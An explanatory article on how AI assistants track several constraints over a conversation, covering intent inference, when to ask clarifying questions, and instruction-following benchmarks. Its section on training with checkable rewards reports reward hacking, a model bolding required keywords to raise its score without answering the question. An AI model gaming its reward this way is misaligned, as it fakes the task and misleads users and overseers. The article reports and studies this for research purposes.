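# How conversational AI assistants handle requests with several constraints and refine them over a dialogue

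## What an assistant must work out from a conversation

Conversational AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini answer requests in ordinary language. Each runs on a large language model, a neural network that takes in text and produces more text, one short piece at a time. People use these assistants for tasks such as writing, planning and programming, and many of their requests come with conditions, such as a length, a budget or a particular reader. After seeing the first answer, they may add a condition they forgot or change one they gave earlier. After several messages, there may be no single sentence that describes what the person now wants, so the assistant has to work it out from the whole conversation.

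A user asks an assistant to plan a dinner for eight people for under 200 euros. One guest has a nut allergy, the food must be ready by seven, and the user wants the plan as a table. The assistant replies with a table of dishes, prices and cooking times. Over the next few messages, the user writes "make it ten people", then "forget the table", then "swap the second dish". The *objective* is the whole outcome the user wants, in this case a successful dinner. A *constraint* is a condition the answer must meet, and a *turn* is one message from either side.

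### Constraints, stated and unstated

The table is a *format constraint*, meaning that it concerns the form of the text and a short program can check it. Checking a menu against the nut allergy takes some understanding of food, because a program that searches for "nut" would reject nutmeg and butternut squash but allow marzipan, which is mostly almonds and sugar. Constraints like this one, on meaning or manner, need a judge and are called *semantic constraints*. *ComplexIF* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark with a fixed set of test tasks and a scoring method, makes the same distinction. Its format constraints include using certain keywords a given number of times, and its semantic constraints include keeping up the persona of a tour guide.

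A program can only partly check the budget. It can add up a column of prices and compare the total with 200, but it can't verify that salmon for eight costs what the table lists. A plan could therefore pass the check and still cost more than the user's budget in the shop.

A request can also have *unstated requirements*, which the user never mentions but the goal implies. For example, the dishes have to fit in one ordinary oven, and the guest with the allergy should get a whole meal, including dessert. People don't write these requirements down because another person would take them for granted. *The Model Says Walk* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. The user needs to drive because the car has to be there, even though walking seems the obvious advice for such a short trip.

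An assistant can't always infer what a request leaves out. The dinner request, for example, doesn't specify whether the user is cooking or ordering in, or whether the 200 euros must cover the wine. A request that lacks information the assistant needs to satisfy the user is an *underspecified request*. Most everyday requests are probably underspecified. The assistant can ask, or it can pick an interpretation, with or without saying so. Asking takes time and patience, but the reply may reveal constraints that the user would otherwise mention only when complaining about the result.

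### Edits and references back

The three later messages look alike but do different things. "Make it ten people" changes a constraint, and "Forget the table" withdraws one. A message such as "my brother is vegetarian" would have added one. *StateWise* (Varshney and Yadav, 2026) builds its tests from these three operations, named ADD, AMEND and REVOKE, along with digressions and returns to the task. In its opening example, the user asks for a bulleted summary, adds a limit of a hundred words, decides against the bullets, asks about something else and then returns to the summary, which should now be within the word limit and have no bullets.

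Even a simple edit can be ambiguous. If a user with a budget of 200 euros changes the number of guests from eight to ten, the budget per guest falls from 25 euros to 20. Read literally, the edit doesn't change the total budget. But a user who had 25 euros per guest in mind would expect the total to rise to 250, and the conversation doesn't show which the user meant.

"Swap the second dish" is a *follow-up reference*, a phrase whose meaning depends on earlier turns. The assistant has to find the dish in its previous answer, where "second" may mean the second row of the table or the second course of the meal. The replacement must also contain no nuts, fit the budget, feed ten and be ready by seven, even though the user doesn't repeat these constraints.

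After all three messages, four of the original constraints still apply, one with a new value: ten guests, under 200 euros, no nuts, and ready by seven. These are the *active constraints*, which the user has stated and not since changed or withdrawn. *Persistence* is the share of active constraints that an answer satisfies. *Relapse* occurs when the assistant keeps obeying a constraint that the user has changed or withdrawn, for instance by producing another table.

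Relapse is tricky to measure because an answer can satisfy an old constraint without the model having reverted to it. If a user changes the number of people to feed from eight to ten, a plan that feeds ten also feeds eight, so a crude count would mark every correct answer as a relapse. Varshney and Yadav therefore exclude changed constraints whose new version implies the old one. They also exclude constraints that the model's answers often meet by accident, such as a ban on a word that an answer might have avoided anyway.

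### No separate record

The assistant doesn't normally keep a running note of all this and update it at each turn. Anthropic's *Using the Messages API*, a guide for developers who build on the Claude models, describes the interface as stateless by default, meaning that the developer's software sends the full conversation history with each request. OpenAI likewise calls each text generation request "independent and stateless" in its documentation. Both companies also offer to store the conversation on their servers, which saves the developer from resending it. The model still has to process the whole conversation, and OpenAI bills all earlier tokens (the word fragments in which a model handles text) as input again, even when its servers link the turns.

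*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes language models as memory-less functions for this reason. The network does not change between calls, so commercial chatbots add earlier output to each new prompt without showing the user. In *Beyond Single-Turn*, a survey of research on multi-turn conversation, Li, Shen and colleagues (2025) write this as π(r<sub>t</sub> | h<sub>t</sub>, z<sub>t</sub>). The model π produces its response r at turn t from the history h and, optionally, extra state z, such as a structured record of the task. A plain chat has no z, so the model has only the transcript to work from.

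In the dinner example, when the user writes "forget the table", the model processes the whole conversation again: the original request, the first table, the change to ten people, the revised table, and the new message. The request for a table and both tables are still in the input, so the model has to give the latest message more weight. The input also includes the assistant's own earlier answers, its *assistant history*, whether they were good or bad. Without them, the model could not tell what "the second dish" refers to. According to Anthropic's guide, developers can write the earlier assistant messages themselves. This also lets researchers plant a mistake in a transcript and see what follows.

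A model doesn't always reread the whole conversation. The amount of text it can handle at once is called its *context window*. Anthropic's *Context windows* puts this at up to a million tokens, depending on the model. Planning a dinner won't come near that limit, but long projects do. Software can then replace the early part of the conversation with a summary, which Anthropic calls compaction, and some chat interfaces drop the oldest messages first. An allergy that the user mentioned only once, at the start, can be lost if the summary omits it or the message is dropped. Many current models also write out reasoning before they answer, and whether they can still use it at the next turn depends on the model. Anthropic's newer large models keep it by default, while its older and smaller ones lose it.

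So if the request is broken down into constraints at all, this must happen inside the network, in the written reasoning, or in software added around the model.

It is hard to see what happens inside the network. *Do Language Models Know Their Own Constraints?* (2026) reports an experiment in which small classifiers, known as probes, were trained to predict from a model's internal state which ingredients it would leave out of a dish. The probes were only modestly more accurate than guessing from each ingredient's usual rate, which was right 77.4% of the time. Asking the model directly was right 87.8% of the time. This is weak evidence that the model keeps a tidy internal checklist, though probes can miss what they aren't built to find. *LLMs Know the Constraint But Do Not Use It* (2026) also describes cases where the network represents an unstated constraint, but the constraint doesn't affect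 the decision.

Written reasoning is easier to inspect and to prompt for. *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent* (2026) tries the simplest version, adding a fixed sentence after each new user message that tells the model to list all the conditions that apply before it answers. Such a list helps only if it is right. When Varshney and Yadav had a small model, Llama-3.1-8B, write down the current constraints before each answer, the list matched the true one 0.3% of the time and the answers got worse. That model is far weaker than the ones behind today's main assistants, so the result shows one way this method can fail but is only weak evidence of how often it fails now.

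Added software can keep the record so that the model doesn't have to reread the conversation to reconstruct it. *ATOD* (2026), a test framework for assistants that handle several goals at once, includes a memory system that stores each goal with its current status, its past statuses and its links to other goals. For the dinner, such a system might mark the table as withdrawn, record that the guest count changed from eight to ten, and link the shopping quantities to the guest count. The software has to extract all this from what the user typed, so it can be wrong too.

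### From slots to scores

Older dialogue systems recorded a user's request in a rigid format. GUS, a travel-planning system from 1977, introduced the *frame*, a form with named slots such as destination city and departure date. Jurafsky and Martin explain in *Speech and Language Processing* (2026) that early commercial systems of this type asked questions until all the slots were full, then queried a database and reported back. For *MultiWOZ*, Budzianowski, Wen and colleagues (2018) collected some 10,000 written conversations between people playing tourists and clerks, all labelled with a fixed list of slots. A system using that list could handle "Make it ten people" by changing eight to ten in the slot for the number of people. But the list has no slot for a nut allergy, a table, or the second of several dishes. A fixed list does provide a clear way to score a system. Jacqmin, Rojas-Barahona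 and Favre (2022), in *Do you follow me?*, describe the two usual measures. *Joint goal accuracy* counts a turn as right only if every slot matches, while *slot accuracy* marks each slot separately. They criticise slot accuracy for overstating a system's performance, since most slots go unmentioned in any given turn, and joint goal accuracy because it can count one early error again at every later turn.

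With a modern assistant there is usually no form to compare, so researchers score the answer itself, one constraint at a time. They check format constraints with a program, which gives the same result every time. For semantic constraints they mostly use an *LLM judge*, a second language model that receives the answer and a yes-or-no question, such as whether every dish is free of nuts. LLM judges can check far more of what people care about, but the score then depends on the judge, and judges disagree often enough to change a model's score by several points.

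Either way, each constraint ends up with a 1 or a 0, and there are two ways to add these up. The *constraint-level pass rate* is the share of all individual constraints satisfied. The *task-level pass rate* is the share of answers that satisfy every constraint at once. Xu and colleagues write the second as a product, v<sub>1</sub> × v<sub>2</sub> × … × v<sub>k</sub>, where each v is the verdict on one constraint, so a single 0 sinks the whole answer. Here are four invented answers to the original dinner request:

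| | Feeds eight | Under 200 euros | No nuts | Ready by seven | Table | All five met |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer 1 | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Answer 2 | yes | yes | no | yes | yes | no |
| Answer 3 | yes | no | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Answer 4 | yes | yes | yes | yes | no | no |

The four answers together meet 17 of 20 constraints, a constraint-level pass rate of 85%. Only one answer meets all of its constraints, so the task-level pass rate is 25%. If all three misses had been in the same answer, the constraint-level rate would still be 85% but the task-level rate would be 75%, so neither rate can be used in place of the other.

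The gap tends to widen as requests include more constraints. If an assistant meets each constraint 90% of the time, and the misses are independent, it meets all five constraints in a request 59% of the time and all ten only 35% of the time. Real misses may not be independent, but Xu and colleagues find that task-level pass rates fall roughly multiplicatively as the number of constraints increases.

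The same pair of measures goes by several names. *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* (2026) reports "hard" and "soft" satisfaction rates on one benchmark and "overall" and "micro" pass rates on another. The hard and overall rates are both task-level. The soft and micro rates differ slightly, as soft averages the share of constraints met in each answer, while micro pools the constraints from all answers. If one answer meets its only constraint and another meets five out of ten, the soft rate is 75% and the micro rate is about 55%.

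Which answers a test scores also matters. Xu and colleagues score only the last one, after a conversation whose earlier turns are fixed, so every model faces the same history. Other tests score every turn, or use a *user simulator*, a language model that plays the user and responds to whatever the assistant just wrote. A simulator is closer to real use and lets an early mistake affect the rest of the conversation, but two models may then end up answering rather different questions.

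Both pass rates weight all constraints equally. In the table above, Answer 2 includes nuts despite a guest's allergy and Answer 4 omits some formatting, yet they get the same score on each measure.

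## Theory: inferring what the user means, and when asking is worth it

A dinner plan for ten people that costs 240 euros breaks a 200-euro budget. The assistant may have added up the prices wrongly. Or it may have taken the budget to be 25 euros per guest, in which case the plan fits a 250-euro total that the user may not have meant. Better arithmetic would fix only the first problem.

Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, separate the two with an equation:

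P(R | C) = Σ<sub>I</sub> P(R | I) × P(I | C)

Here C is the conversation so far, R is a response, and I is an intent, one of the things the user might want. P(I | C) is the chance that the model arrives at that intent given the conversation, a step Liu and colleagues call inference. P(R | I) is the chance that it produces the response given that intent, a step they call execution. The sum runs over all possible intents.

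Suppose the user who wrote "make it ten people" was thinking of 25 euros per guest and wants a plan that uses the full 250. Suppose also that the model interprets the message that way 20% of the time and otherwise keeps the total at 200. It produces a good plan 90% of the time when it uses the right budget, and never when it uses the wrong one. The chance of a good plan is then 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0, or 18%. Perfect execution would raise that only to 20%, while interpreting the message correctly 80% of the time, with execution unchanged, would raise it to 72%.

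Probability theory gives P(R | I, C) for the execution term, but Liu and colleagues drop the C by assuming that the rest of the conversation makes no difference once the intent is fixed. That is a strong assumption, because the model's input includes its own earlier answers. The model could correctly infer that the budget is now 250 euros and still copy quantities for eight people from its first table.

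### Can larger models close the gap?

Liu and colleagues argue that larger models and better training cannot fix the inference term on their own. Users leave things out, so several intents can lead to the same words. The uncertainty about intent that remains after reading the conversation is the conditional entropy, H(I | C), which is one bit for two equally likely intents. If nothing in the conversation shows whether the budget is 200 or 250 euros, no model can recover the answer from the text. The model has to rely on what a typical user would mean, and on this account a larger model only gets better at predicting that.

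The point about missing information is right, but the conclusion doesn't follow. Knowing what typical users mean helps whenever the user is typical, which is often. A model can also ask which budget applies, hedge by planning a 200-euro dinner with 50 euros of optional extras, or wait for more details before committing to a plan. Training can change how readily a model does any of these.

As evidence, Liu and colleagues reanalyse an experiment from *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban, Hayashi and colleagues, 2025). Laban and colleagues gave 15 models the same requests either complete or as sharded conversations, in which a simulated user reveals at most one piece of the request per turn. Liu and colleagues write that sharding lowers performance by about 60% relative to complete requests, whatever the model, but 60% is almost certainly the share of performance the models kept.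 The original results list each model's sharded score as a percentage of its score on complete requests. These percentages range from 50.5 to 66.1 with a mean of 61, so the average loss is 39%, as Laban and colleagues report.

The loss varies between models, and one lost half its performance while another lost a third. But it depends surprisingly little on how strong the model is. The five models with the lowest scores on complete requests kept 57% of their performance on average, the middle five 64% and the top five 62%.

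The loss also varies among newer models. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What If LLMs Ate Their Words*, ran the same kind of test on five models and found that scores, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell by between 0.137 (GPT-5.6 Luna) and 0.224 (Qwen3-14B). Grok 4.5 scored best on complete requests but did not have the smallest loss. The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy* reports that in a retest by Laban's team, the average loss shrank only from 39% to 33%, though some models lost just 10 to 20% on Python tasks.

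A more basic problem with using this experiment to show an information limit is that Laban and colleagues designed the conversations to end with enough information to solve the task. When they gave models all the pieces at once, as a list, performance averaged 95.1% of its level on the original requests. An ideal reader would have almost no uncertainty left by the last turn. Missing information can explain a wrong guess early on, but not a wrong answer after the user has supplied everything.

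Training also helps a great deal. In *Found in Conversation*, Chen, Wu and Leskovec (2026) trained five small models, with 3 to 14 billion parameters, on maths problems to hold off or ask while details were missing. They then trained each model to answer at the end of a sharded conversation as its original version did when it saw all the pieces at once. Each model was in effect its own teacher, with no extra information about the problem. This closed 75 to 100% of the gap between sharded and single-message scores. Llama-3.1-8B, for example, rose from 44.7% to 71.7% on sharded conversations, while the original model scored 71.5% when given everything in one message.

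In *MAIGO*, Zheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) used a related method, training a model towards the replies it would be more likely to give if its own earlier answers were deleted from the conversation. Across maths, database, programming and tool-use tasks, Qwen2.5-7B kept 84.1% of its performance after this training, up from 66.5%. Both studies used small models and cooperative simulated users, so they don't show that training solves the problem in ordinary use, but they are enough to reject the claim that training can't close this gap.

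### Rewriting the conversation

As a remedy, Liu and colleagues propose a *mediator*, a language model placed between the user and the assistant. It rewrites the conversation as one complete request in the user's voice, and the assistant answers that request instead of the conversation. For the dinner, it might write: "Plan a dinner for ten people for under 250 euros, with no nuts, ready by seven. I don't need a table."

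In theory, the 250 would come from the user's history. Someone who has always set budgets per guest is probably doing so again, so past conversations can reduce uncertainty about the current one. Another model extracts such lessons by comparing failed conversations with successful versions of the same request, and writes a short list of rules for the mediator to follow. This works without retraining any of the models.

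Liu and colleagues tested this on programming, database queries, tool use and maths. The mediator raised average scores on sharded conversations from 53.6 to 73.9 for GPT-4o-mini, from 48.5 to 72.6 for GPT-5.2, and from 60.8 to 81.9 for DeepSeek-V3.2-Thinking. These gains recovered between half and two thirds of the points the models had lost relative to complete requests. Results also varied less between repeated runs. GPT-4o-mini improved much less with two other methods, scoring 54.7 with a summary of the conversation and 56.5 with Mem0, a system that stores facts and retrieves them later.

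These gains are large, but they probably don't come from knowing the user. Laban and colleagues used a much simpler method, in which the simulated user repeated every piece of the request in one last message. On the same four kinds of task, this raised GPT-4o-mini's score from 50.4 to 66.5, about four fifths of the mediator's gain, with no user history. (The comparison is rough, because Liu and colleagues also put the pieces into a more logical order, and in real use nobody knows which message will be the last.) The example rules that Liu and colleagues print are general advice on rewriting, such as collecting all the numbers the user gave, ignoring the AI's responses and removing phrases like "by the way". None describes one person's habits, and the benchmark's simulated users have few habits to learn. The results are good evidence for gathering the request into one place, but they barely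 test the idea of learning how a particular user talks.

The mediator also needs past failures and successes to compare. In the experiment, the researchers paired five requests per task that had failed as sharded conversations with their complete versions, which had succeeded. A real service would have to find such pairs in its logs and work out which conversations had gone well, and a new user wouldn't have any. If neither the conversation nor the history shows what the budget is, the mediator has to guess like any other model, and the assistant receives that guess as a plain instruction with no indication that it is uncertain.

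### When a question is worth asking

Liu and colleagues prefer rewriting to asking because, they argue, users expect an immediate answer and tire of repeated questions. That is a claim about costs, and decision theory offers a way to weigh it. An assistant that acts now picks the response with the highest expected value, given how likely it thinks each intent is. If it asks first, it can pick the best response after hearing the reply:

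Value of acting now = max<sub>a</sub> Σ<sub>I</sub> P(I) × V(a, I)

Value of asking = Σ<sub>r</sub> P(r) × max<sub>a</sub> Σ<sub>I</sub> P(I | r) × V(a, I) − cost

V(a, I) is how much response a is worth to a user with intent I, and r is a possible reply to the question. The *value of information* is the improvement expected from the reply. A question is worth asking when its value of information exceeds the burden of asking.

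Suppose the assistant thinks there is a 60% chance that the user is cooking the dinner and a 40% chance that they are ordering it in. The right kind of plan is worth 10 points to the user and the wrong kind is worth 1. Planning for cooking straight away has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 1 = 6.4 points. Asking always leads to the right plan, and if answering takes time and patience worth 1 point, asking is worth 10 − 1 = 9 points, so the assistant should ask. Asking would still be better if the assistant could send a long reply containing both plans, worth 8 points either way.

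Now suppose the assistant is 90% sure that the 200 euros must cover the wine. If it is wrong, the plan is still worth 7, because the user can easily spend a little more on food. Acting now is worth 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 7 = 9.7, and asking is still worth 9, so the assistant should go ahead with the plan without asking. In both cases, the value of information is the chance that the more likely reading is wrong times the value the mistake would lose, which is 0.4 × 9 = 3.6 for the cooking question and 0.1 × 3 = 0.3 for the wine question.

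Asking is less valuable when the user can correct a wrong answer. Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, point out that earlier work on clarification generally treats the assistant's answer as the end of the conversation, although a real user can reply that it is wrong. If reading and correcting a wrong plan reduces the value to the user by 2 points, planning for cooking straight away is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 8 = 9.2, slightly more than asking. This reasoning wouldn't apply if the assistant had already placed a non-refundable catering order.

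Many systems use *information gain* instead, which measures how much a reply is expected to reduce uncertainty about the intent:

Information gain = H(I) − Σ<sub>r</sub> P(r) × H(I | r)

Settling the cooking question yields 0.97 bits, and settling the wine question yields 0.47. Information gain ranks these two questions correctly. But suppose the assistant is also unsure whether the guests are family or colleagues, thinks each equally likely, and would serve them the same food. Settling that question yields a full bit, the most of the three, but the answer wouldn't change the plan. Information gain doesn't measure how a reply would affect what the assistant does, and it leaves out the burden of asking unless the designer adds a separate penalty.

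### Agents that decide whether to ask

A real assistant isn't given a list of possible intents with probabilities, so REVOIR, a system built by Nguyen-Hien and colleagues, uses a language model to generate one. In their question-answering test, the model proposes five things the user might mean, scores how well each fits the conversation, and proposes five questions to ask. For each question, the system simulates how a user with each intent would reply, updates the probabilities of the intents, and has the model estimate how good the resulting answer would be. It asks the best question only if the estimated value of doing so is higher than that of answering now. The estimate penalizes messages by length once they exceed a set number of words.

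The test used CondAmbigQA, a set of 2,000 ambiguous questions, each with a list of possible meanings. A simulated user had one meaning in mind, and an LLM judge graded the final answer. REVOIR gave more correct answers than agents that reasoned in writing before deciding whether to ask, which seldom asked anything. When the answer ended the conversation, a version of the same system that used information gain was about as accurate as REVOIR, perhaps slightly more so, but it asked more questions. With GPT-5.4-mini, that version and another method based on uncertainty asked 1.3 to 2.8 times as many questions as REVOIR. When the user could correct a wrong answer, REVOIR was the most accurate method. In tests with the smaller Llama-3.1-8B, it was also the only method whose total number of questions and corrections fell once corrections were possible.

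Nguyen-Hien and colleagues also tested REVOIR on ADAPT, a simulated kitchen where an agent prepares meals for a user with hidden preferences, such as non-dairy milk. Given examples of other users' preferences, REVOIR satisfied 56 to 59% of the current user's preferences. An agent trained to ask questions satisfied 44% and asked roughly five times as many questions. Without the examples, REVOIR roughly matched an agent that always asked, while asking one eleventh as many questions. REVOIR looks only one question ahead, so it can miss a question that is useful only in combination with another. The tests also used simulated users. When people checked the question-answering test, they agreed with the simulated user about whether to accept an answer in 72 of 89 cases.

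Deng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain*, trained a small model to ask the questions on behalf of a separate agent. Their tests come from τ-Bench, in which an agent uses tools such as order look-ups to help a simulated customer. After each tool call, the small model either asks the customer something or stays silent. During training, its reward was the change in how probable it found the customer's true goal:

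Reward = (1/L) × [log P(G | x, Q, A) − log P(G | x)]

G is the text of the true goal, L is its length in tokens, x is the conversation so far, Q is the question, and A is the customer's answer. Asking nothing earns zero, and a question that only adds confusion earns a negative reward. The researchers also had the simulated customer give details only in reply to specific questions, because with a more generous customer the model could have earned the reward by asking something vague.

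They trained the model, Qwen3-1.7B, on retail tasks and tested it with five different agents on 115 new retail tasks and 50 airline tasks. Average success rose from 23.6% to 27.3%, with the model asking 1.2 questions per task. An untrained model more than four times the size asked 2.6 questions per task, and success fell slightly to 23.0%. Most of the improvement came from the airline tasks, where success rose by 5.4 percentage points. That is fewer than three extra tasks per agent, so the size of the effect is uncertain. The training method also needs a written statement of the customer's true goal, which a company wouldn't normally have for real conversations.

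When Deng and colleagues varied the maximum number of questions, one agent's success rate rose from about 15% to over 21% at a moderate limit, then levelled off or fell at higher limits. In the theory, an extra answer can never make the expected outcome worse if getting it takes no time or effort, because an ideal assistant could ignore it. But a language model has to process the extra text, and Deng and colleagues suggest that this text distracts it.

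Understanding the customer was also only part of the problem. Qwen3-8B, the second-weakest agent, succeeded on 15.4% of tasks without clarification and 17.8% with it. It reached only 18% when the researchers gave it the customer's full intent at the start, so nearly all its remaining failures were in execution. DeepSeek-V3.2, which was much better at the tasks to begin with, gained more from clarification, rising from 33.3% to 39.7%.

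## Tests of many constraints in one answer

An assistant can understand a request and still miss some of its constraints, and each added constraint is another way for the answer to fail. Tests of how well assistants meet many constraints at once state every constraint outright, so the results depend little on guessing what the user means.

The best-known test is IFEval, which Zhou, Lu and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models*. It has 541 prompts, each with one or more constraints from a list of 25 types, such as a minimum number of words, a fixed closing phrase or a ban on commas. A short program checks each constraint. GPT-4 met 83.6% of the constraints overall, and all the constraints in 76.9% of the prompts.

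Even these checks can go wrong. If a user wants an email to end with "P.S. I do like the cake" and the model puts that line in bold, a simple text match fails because of the asterisks that mark bold type. Zhou and colleagues therefore also report a looser score, which ignores such marks and allows for an extra first or last line, such as "Sure, here it is". But the looser score can pass an answer that is over its word limit, because removing a line can bring it under.

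IFEval no longer distinguishes the leading models because it is too easy. Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following*, report scores above 80% for models with as few as 2 billion parameters. They suspected that models had learned IFEval's 25 types of constraint rather than how to follow constraints in general, so they wrote 58 new types and attached them to 300 requests from real chatbot users. One requires a 2:1 ratio of statements to questions, and another requires every nth word to be in French. On this test, called IFBench, GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored below 50%. The drop doesn't prove that models had overfitted to IFEval, because the new constraints are harder as well as unfamiliar.

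### Training on checkable constraints

A program that checks constraints can also help train a model to follow them. In *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards*, the model writes several answers to each prompt, a program scores them, and training makes the high-scoring answers more likely. Pyatkin and colleagues did this with IFEval's 25 constraint types and 29 others, none of them from IFBench. The 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 model's score rose from 81.1% to 92.2% on IFEval and from 25.5% to 44.6% on IFBench, which shows that much of the skill carried over to constraints not used in training. Training on prompts with up to five or six constraints worked better than training on prompts with fewer, even though the test prompts had at most three.

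Training lowered the model's score on AlpacaEval 2, a test of general answer quality, from 33.5 to 21.3. In one example, the user asks how much a flower shop should cut its prices, and wants the answer to include certain keywords and some highlighted passages. The model just repeats the keywords in bold, which is *reward hacking*, or raising the measured score without doing the task. When Pyatkin and colleagues added a reward for general quality, the AlpacaEval score recovered to 31.6, but the IFBench score dropped to 30%, erasing most of the gain on unfamiliar constraints.

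Later methods may involve less of a trade-off. *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* compares a corrected training method with the standard one on IFBench prompts. The corrected method won 1,065 of 1,500 pairwise comparisons, tied 213 and lost 222. *VerIF* (2025) combines program checks with an LLM judge during training and reports gains on constraint types not in the training data. Without the judge, the trained model scored 59% instead of 72% on CFBench, which tests a broader range of constraints.

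### How ComplexIF builds its tasks

*AdvancedIF* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) tests semantic constraints with 1,645 conversations written by experts, each with up to 20 yes-or-no criteria for an LLM judge. GPT-5 did best, meeting every criterion in 86.9% of single-message requests, 73.9% of conversations with instructions carried over from earlier turns, and 72.8% of those with a system prompt, which contains a developer's standing instructions. These scores probably understate how models do on typical requests, because the experts kept only prompts that had already made a model fail.

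ComplexIF, the benchmark by Xu and colleagues, draws on both IFBench and AdvancedIF. Its format tasks use 54 of IFBench's constraint types, and a series of automatic steps turns them into conversations:

1. A language model takes an existing request and removes any instructions about form, leaving a topic.
2. A user simulator plans between four and ten user messages on that topic, asking only for content.
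3. Software draws one to three constraints, and a model works each one into a user message. A program discards the task if a number or quoted phrase has changed.
4. A strong model, GPT-5.4 or Claude Opus 4.6, plays the assistant, while the simulator adapts each planned message to the replies.
5. The strong model writes up to eight final answers, and the task stays in the benchmark only if at least one of them meets every constraint.

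The last step removes tasks whose constraints contradict each other or don't suit the topic. This step is still lenient, since it can keep a task that the strong model failed seven times out of eight. Each tested model then writes one final answer to the same fixed conversation.

In one task, the user asks for a poem and later adds a rule that each new sentence must start with the last word of the previous one. After some changes of tone, the user asks for a final revision without repeating the rule. Claude Opus 4.6 fails because it ends one sentence with "sea" and starts the next with "Sea-light". Gemini 3.1 Pro follows the rule throughout.

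There are 1,245 format tasks and 1,471 semantic ones. For the semantic tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote new conversations and criteria modelled on those in AdvancedIF, with a median of six criteria per task. In one task, the assistant plays "Pixel", a social media strategist whose knowledge ends in early 2023. When the user asks which hashtags are popular in June 2024, the assistant should admit that limit. Gemini 3.1 Pro keeps up Pixel's cheerful tone but presents its advice as the latest trends.

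Xu and colleagues tested 14 models. Gemini 3.1 Pro did best on format tasks, meeting every constraint in 48.4% of them, while the average was 25.1%. Claude Opus 4.6 did best on semantic tasks, scoring 76.5%, and the weakest model scored 53.0%. The difference between the two kinds of task is even larger for single constraints. Models met 90.6% of the semantic criteria but only 37.5% of the format constraints.

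Claude Opus 4.6 had an advantage on the semantic tasks because they were filtered to keep only those it could solve. It was also one of the three judges, although the other two also ranked it first. The open-weight models, whose trained networks are published for others to run, mostly had reasoning switched off, while the proprietary models had it on, so the results don't compare the two groups fairly.

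### Why successes cluster

On the format tasks, the average task-level pass rate is 33.4% with one constraint, 20.5% with two and 12.5% with three. The rate falls more slowly than it would if models had an independent 33.4% chance of meeting each constraint. They would then meet two constraints 11.2% of the time (0.334²) and three 3.7% of the time (0.334³), which is less than a third of the actual 12.5%.

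Part of the explanation is that 33.4% is an average over strong and weak models. Suppose one model meets each constraint 60% of the time and another 20%. Squaring their 40% average gives 16% for two constraints, but the models meet both constraints 36% and 4% of the time, an average of 20%. Averaging first gives too low a figure because the stronger model contributes most of the joint successes.

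In ComplexIF, this effect is small. Raising each of the 14 models' single-constraint rates to the right power before averaging gives 12.3% and 5.0%, still far below the observed rates.

The constraints themselves also differ between smaller and larger tasks. Models met 33.4% of the individual constraints in one-constraint tasks, 40.1% in two-constraint tasks and 37.6% in three-constraint tasks. The solvability filter is a more likely explanation than added constraints making each one easier. Suppose the strong model meets a certain hard constraint one time in ten. With eight attempts, a task with only that constraint has a 57% chance of staying in the benchmark. A task with two such constraints has only an 8% chance if they are independent. Hard constraints therefore stay in the benchmark more often when they appear alone, and the larger tasks end up with easier ones.

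The table shows how far each adjustment goes. The last row uses each model's own constraint-level rate on tasks of the same size.

| Every constraint met | One constraint | Two constraints | Three constraints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observed average | 33.4% | 20.5% | 12.5% |
| Independent, using the average single-constraint rate | 33.4% | 11.2% | 3.7% |
| Independent, using each model's single-constraint rate | 33.4% | 12.3% | 5.0% |
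| Independent, using each model's rate on tasks of that size | 33.4% | 17.2% | 6.2% |

That leaves about three points unexplained with two constraints and six with three. Xu and colleagues found gaps of the same size, and every model did better than it would have if meeting one constraint were independent of meeting the others. They attribute this to some tasks making every constraint harder to meet.

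Successes cluster this way only if easy constraints tend to appear together. If software drew constraints at random, easy ones would often land next to hard ones, and the average joint success rate would be about what multiplication predicts. Suppose instead that half of all tasks have constraints that a model meets 60% of the time, and the other half have constraints it meets 20% of the time. The model then meets both constraints in 20% of two-constraint tasks and all three in 11% of three-constraint tasks, close to the observed figures. If every two-constraint task paired an easy constraint with a hard one, the model would meet both only 12% of the time.

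Constraints in the same task share a topic, a conversation and a single answer, and any of these can make all the constraints easier or harder to meet. For example, a longer answer gives the model more chances to break any rule that applies to every sentence. Of the 1,168 tasks that Xu and colleagues used for this analysis, 36% were solved by none of the 14 models and 4% were solved by all of them.

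Failures to meet semantic criteria also tend to occur in the same answers. On tasks with 15 to 20 such criteria, models met 84% of the criteria and met all of them 28.3% of the time. If each criterion were met independently, that second figure would be about 6%. However, there are only 24 such tasks, and the judge graded all of a task's criteria together, which may have made its verdicts more alike.

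### Is there a threshold?

ComplexIF has at most three format constraints per task, so it can't show what happens when a user adds many more. *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* (Vasileva, 2026) tested 15 models on requests with one to twelve constraints, drawn from 36 types that a program can check. The models fully satisfied 70.7% of requests with one constraint, 5.7% of those with eight and 1.4% of those with twelve. Vasileva calls this drop a "phase transition" and concludes that models stop performing reliably beyond five or six constraints.

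A phase transition usually means an abrupt change, such as water freezing at 0°C. Here it would mean that success stays high up to some number of constraints and then suddenly drops. The averages don't show this. Vasileva fits them with a smooth curve, where k is the number of constraints:

Share of requests fully satisfied = e<sup>−0.376k</sup> + 0.003

The success rate falls from 69% with one constraint to 47% with two and 33% with three. Each further constraint lowers it by roughly another third, with no abrupt change at five or six. Vasileva defines each model's limit as the point where its success rate falls below 50%, but that threshold is arbitrary, and a threshold of 80% would give a different limit.

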